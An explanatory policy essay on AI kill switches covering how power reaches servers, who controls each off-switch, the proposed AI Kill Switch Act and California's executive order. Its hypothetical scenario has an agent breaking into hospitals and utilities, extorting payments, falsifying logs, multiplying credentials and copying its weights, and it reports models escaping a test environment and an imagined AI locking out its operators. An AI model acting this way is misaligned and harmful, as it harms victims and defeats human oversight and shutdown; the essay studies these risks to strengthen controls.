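In a national catastrophe, a government might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore chose a less extreme scenario, in which a moderately capable agent runs on hardware that people can identify.

A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent in a *colocation* data centre, where many companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs.

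The firm's monitoring shows nothing because the logs are false. Nobody can revoke all of the agent's credentials, since it has created new ones and there is no complete list. The developer can't shut it down either, because the licence gives the developer no control over the retrained agent or the hardware.

The data centre's operator is in a better position, because its staff could turn off the power to the firm's racks without reading a log or knowing a password. But they would be cutting off a paying customer, perhaps on a stranger's word, and the customer might sue. A clause in the lease could allow the operator to disconnect a tenant in an emergency and protect the operator from liability if it acted in good faith. Such a clause would be easier to arrange than a change in electricity law.

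Turning off the racks would stop the agent running on them, but its credentials would still work at hundreds of organisations. Each organisation would have to find and remove the accounts before somebody else, or another copy of the agent, used them.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail today. One is that the hardware may be hard to find. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so an agent could run in many more places, and these are smaller and less conspicuous. The law and the institutions involved add several uncertainties. Another obstacle is on-site backup power, which is designed to keep the computers running when the grid connection fails.

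### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a typical large data centre in stages:

1. A high-voltage line feeds a *substation*, where transformers lower the voltage. The utility can usually open the breakers on its side from a distant control room.
2. The data centre's own switching equipment distributes the power and selects between the grid and the generators.
3. Batteries supply the computers for a few minutes if the grid fails.
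4. Generators, usually diesel, start automatically and take over from the batteries, often within a minute.
5. Cables and power strips carry the supply to the racks.
6. Each server converts the electricity to the low voltage that its chips need.

The utility controls only the first part of the power path. When it opens its breakers, the equipment further along responds as it would to a storm outage, by switching to backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

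In northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched themselves from the grid to their backup supplies without the grid operator asking them to. The sudden loss of so much demand was itself a problem for the grid's operators, and deliberately disconnecting a very large site could cause a similar one.

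Backup power can keep a data centre running for much longer than people can wait in an emergency. Suppose a site has enough diesel for 48 hours at full load. If somebody turned off nine-tenths of the servers and kept only those running the agent, the same fuel could last up to 20 days. Some AI data centres also generate much of their own electricity with gas turbines, so they depend less on the grid.

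A switch after the batteries avoids all of this. Some computer rooms have an *emergency power-off* button near the exit, mainly for fires, which disconnects the equipment from both the grid and the backup supply. It cuts power immediately, but usually to only one room, and someone has to be there to press it. People have pressed these buttons by mistake, so some operators leave them out where electrical rules permit.

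| Switch | Who controls it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers at the substation | The utility, or the site's owner if it owns the substation | Potentially everything, on backup power |
| Emergency power-off | Staff in the building | Other rooms |
| Breakers feeding a row of racks | The data centre's operator | Other rows |
| Power strip or server management controller | The operator or the tenant | Other servers |

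The best place to cut power to an agent running in one known building is between the batteries and the chips, a part of the power path that the operator's staff control. Staff may normally operate the breakers there through building-management software. If the agent operates that software, staff may have to open the breakers by hand. This may require a trained electrician, because a mistake with a large breaker can cause a dangerous electric arc.

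The utility's meter could show zero while diesel generators powered every server, so only a reading taken at the racks would confirm that the agent's servers are off.

### Known locations, copies and speed

Some researchers took the more optimistic view in 2025 that shutting down an AI system is technically straightforward if it is confined to known data centres. In September 2026, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, similarly called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable" (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

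The optimists and the Brown paper start from different assumptions:

| | Shutdown is easy if | Shutdown is hard if |
|---|---|---|
| Location | People know which servers run the system | They have to search many small or leased sites |
| Copies | The system runs only on those servers | Other copies exist, perhaps abroad |
| Speed | A willing operator acts in minutes | An unwilling operator waits for a court order |

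Vermeer disagrees with Colgan and colleagues less than it first appears. He considers a worldwide shutdown "almost impossible", but thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting power probably won't work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Vermeer mainly describes companies that want to stop their own servers, while the Brown paper by Colgan and colleagues is about authorities who have to make somebody else do it.

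The assumption about speed is the hardest of the three to defend. Suppose an agent has obtained a one-terabyte copy of its model and has somewhere to send it. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes about 13 minutes. A judge's order would come too late even if it were signed within an hour, which would be remarkably quick.

It usually makes sense to disconnect the network before cutting the power. The operator can unplug a tenant's network cables within minutes and plug them back in if the alarm was false. The servers keep running, so investigators can examine their memory, which a power cut would erase. However, the AI agent may have more than one connection, or copies elsewhere.

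The Brown paper's pessimism about cutting power through the grid is justified, but it doesn't apply to the operator's own switches, which work well on servers whose location is known. If nobody can find the chips, only something like an expiring permit can stop them, and the chips would have to be built to require one.

### Narrow and broad interventions

A government that decides to stop an AI system must choose which switch to use. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the switches by level, from hardware up to software and communications. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, the people with technical control of a switch there, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

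Most levels offer both narrow and broad interventions. On the network, somebody can block a single address or disconnect many. In the data centre, they can disconnect one chip or the entire building. A broad intervention cuts off more of what the agent might be using, but does more damage to everyone else.

Applied to the agent in the leased data centre, the choices look roughly like this:

| Level | Narrow | Broad | Intervention owner |
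|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Revoke one stolen credential | Reset every account at a hospital | The organisation that runs the accounts |
| Model | Stop one agent | Stop every agent the firm runs | The firm |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect the building | Network providers or the data centre's operator |
| Power inside the building | Turn off one server | Turn off a whole room | The data centre's operator |
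| Grid | Disconnect one site | Disconnect a substation that serves several sites | The utility |

Even the narrowest option in the last row cuts off every tenant in the building. The table doesn't include the developer, whom most people would probably call first.

Feldgoise and colleagues note that different incidents need different off-switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the account or address. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to act together.

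Before issuing an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns the relevant switch and how to reach them, and how to verify that the intervention worked. They could settle much of this in advance. Whatever Congress decides, it would be useful to have a printed list of data centre operators with telephone numbers that are answered at night.

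### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, then introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July (U.S. Congress, 2026).

Lieu's posted text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days earlier, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to:

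- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or kinds of use;
- shut the system down.

When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident", in which a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend. The term also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Events during structured testing don't count.

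A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance by an audit, an on-site inspection or similar means. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

The requirement to verify is the best part of the bill because it doesn't leave confirmation to the company alone. However, the department could rely on *telemetry*, the data a system reports about itself, which the agent in the Brown scenario was falsifying. An inspector with a current meter would be harder to fool. The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a system after a shutdown.

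The bill would do little about the leased data centre. The mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from its agent, so it probably wouldn't be covered. The developer may well be covered but can't control the agent, and the colocation operator only rents out space and power. The department could change the definitions by rule, so it might be able to include mid-sized firms later.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Hall reported in mid-September that it was still in committee. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

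### California's executive order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. News reports described it as reviving the kill switch, and Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that it brought back parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years before.

The order told the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, but it doesn't require any company to build a switch. The agency first had to consult national experts and the state's emergency services office. It had to address whether a kill switch for the most advanced models was technically feasible and likely to work, with an independent organisation verifying it "on an ongoing basis". It also had to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies' laboratories.

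California's recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the shutdown power as covering systems that state officials "deem dangerous". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* said on 23 November that neither the recommendations nor the federal proposals it discussed had become law.

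### Whether the stop has to bypass the AI system

Neither the federal bill nor California's order requires the shutdown command to travel by a path that is independent of the AI system. The bill requires a "technical capability" to shut the system down, but doesn't specify what the command may pass through. The German broadcaster DW explains that a company would disable or slow some technical processes rather than use a physical switch. A company could apparently comply with a button on an internal web page, even if its own AI agent maintained the page and could change what the button did.

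The bill treats an AI system's interference with a shutdown as a covered incident. This gives the government a reason to act after the shutdown path has failed but doesn't prevent the failure.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. According to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), it is still unclear even who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

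One extra sentence in the federal rules could close much of the gap by requiring the shutdown to work even if the AI system is unresponsive or hostile and controls every computer it can normally reach. California's independent verifiers could then test this by having staff stop a model without using any account, screen or network that the model or its agents can change. Physical switches may be expensive to install across dozens of data centres, so a company could start with the controls that revoke the model's credentials and cut its network connections.

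### False alarms and automatic triggers

A working off-switch can still do harm if someone uses it for the wrong reason. The federal bill defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that it could cover common behaviour, since language models often pursue something slightly different from what their developers intended. The bill does require the department's response to be proportionate. Bureau of AI argues more generally that emergency powers are risky when nobody has defined what evidence justifies a shutdown or tested the procedure.

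Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software would then trigger the shutdown in cases where a person might be too slow.

How much that software should be allowed to stop depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose an AI monitor checks a million agent runs a day and wrongly raises a severe alarm in one of every 100,000. That is ten false alarms a day, or 300 in a month. If it also catches one real emergency that month, only one alarm in 301 is real. An operator might tolerate having 300 individual runs stopped by mistake each month, but not 300 shutdowns of the whole data centre.

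The monitor could therefore stop individual runs automatically and call a person before taking any broader action. It should never be able to block a person's command to stop. Otherwise, a fault that made the monitor miss a danger could also prevent people from responding to it.

People can also be too slow to use a switch they control. Vermeer says that companies have an incentive not to use one, even where it is trivial to build, because a shutdown loses them business and disrupts their operations. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond. A written rule that lets the engineer on duty stop a model without asking an executive would help, as long as the company doesn't punish the engineer for a reasonable false alarm.

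### Abuse of the power to order a shutdown

Like the power to withhold permits, the power to order a shutdown is open to abuse. A government could use it to silence a service before an election, for example. The federal bill offers some protection by requiring the department to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and to report to Congress afterwards. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

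But the order would stay in force during reconsideration. The department would have five days to respond, and if it didn't, the company would lose. An innocent company could be offline for most of a week before anyone outside the government ruled on its case.

An appeal rightly doesn't suspend the order, because a shutdown delayed by an appeal would be useless in an emergency. A better safeguard would be for the order to lapse after a short period, such as three days, unless a judge extended it. Officials could still act at once but would soon have to show their evidence.

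Intruders could also misuse the switch by forging an order to shut down a service that millions of people use. This risk is a reason to authenticate orders carefully, perhaps with signatures from two officials and a telephone call to a known number. It is also a reason not to connect every data centre to a single national switch. If the order goes to the operator's staff instead, at least one more person has to agree that it makes sense.

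The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. In that situation, people could still cut the power with a hand-operated breaker, but not with a switch that required one of those passwords.

### Services that depend on the system

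Hospitals, banks and emergency services may rely on the model that the government wants to stop, or on other computers in the same building. Disconnecting the whole site could then hurt more people than the agent would. The federal bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether work could be moved to a backup.

A backup has to be ready before the emergency. Cutting power to a data centre would also stop any earlier version of the model running there, and that version might share the fault that made the shutdown necessary. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations would do better to keep a daily copy of the schedule that staff can read without the agent, and to practise working from it for a morning.

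Operators can also arrange their machines to make it easier to shut down one system without shutting down others. If a data centre keeps a hospital's records and a stranger's experimental agent on the same server, nobody can cut the power to one without the other. Putting the most autonomous agents on separate racks, with their own breakers and network connections, would be somewhat less efficient, but it would let the operator turn those racks off at any hour without first finding out who else was using them.
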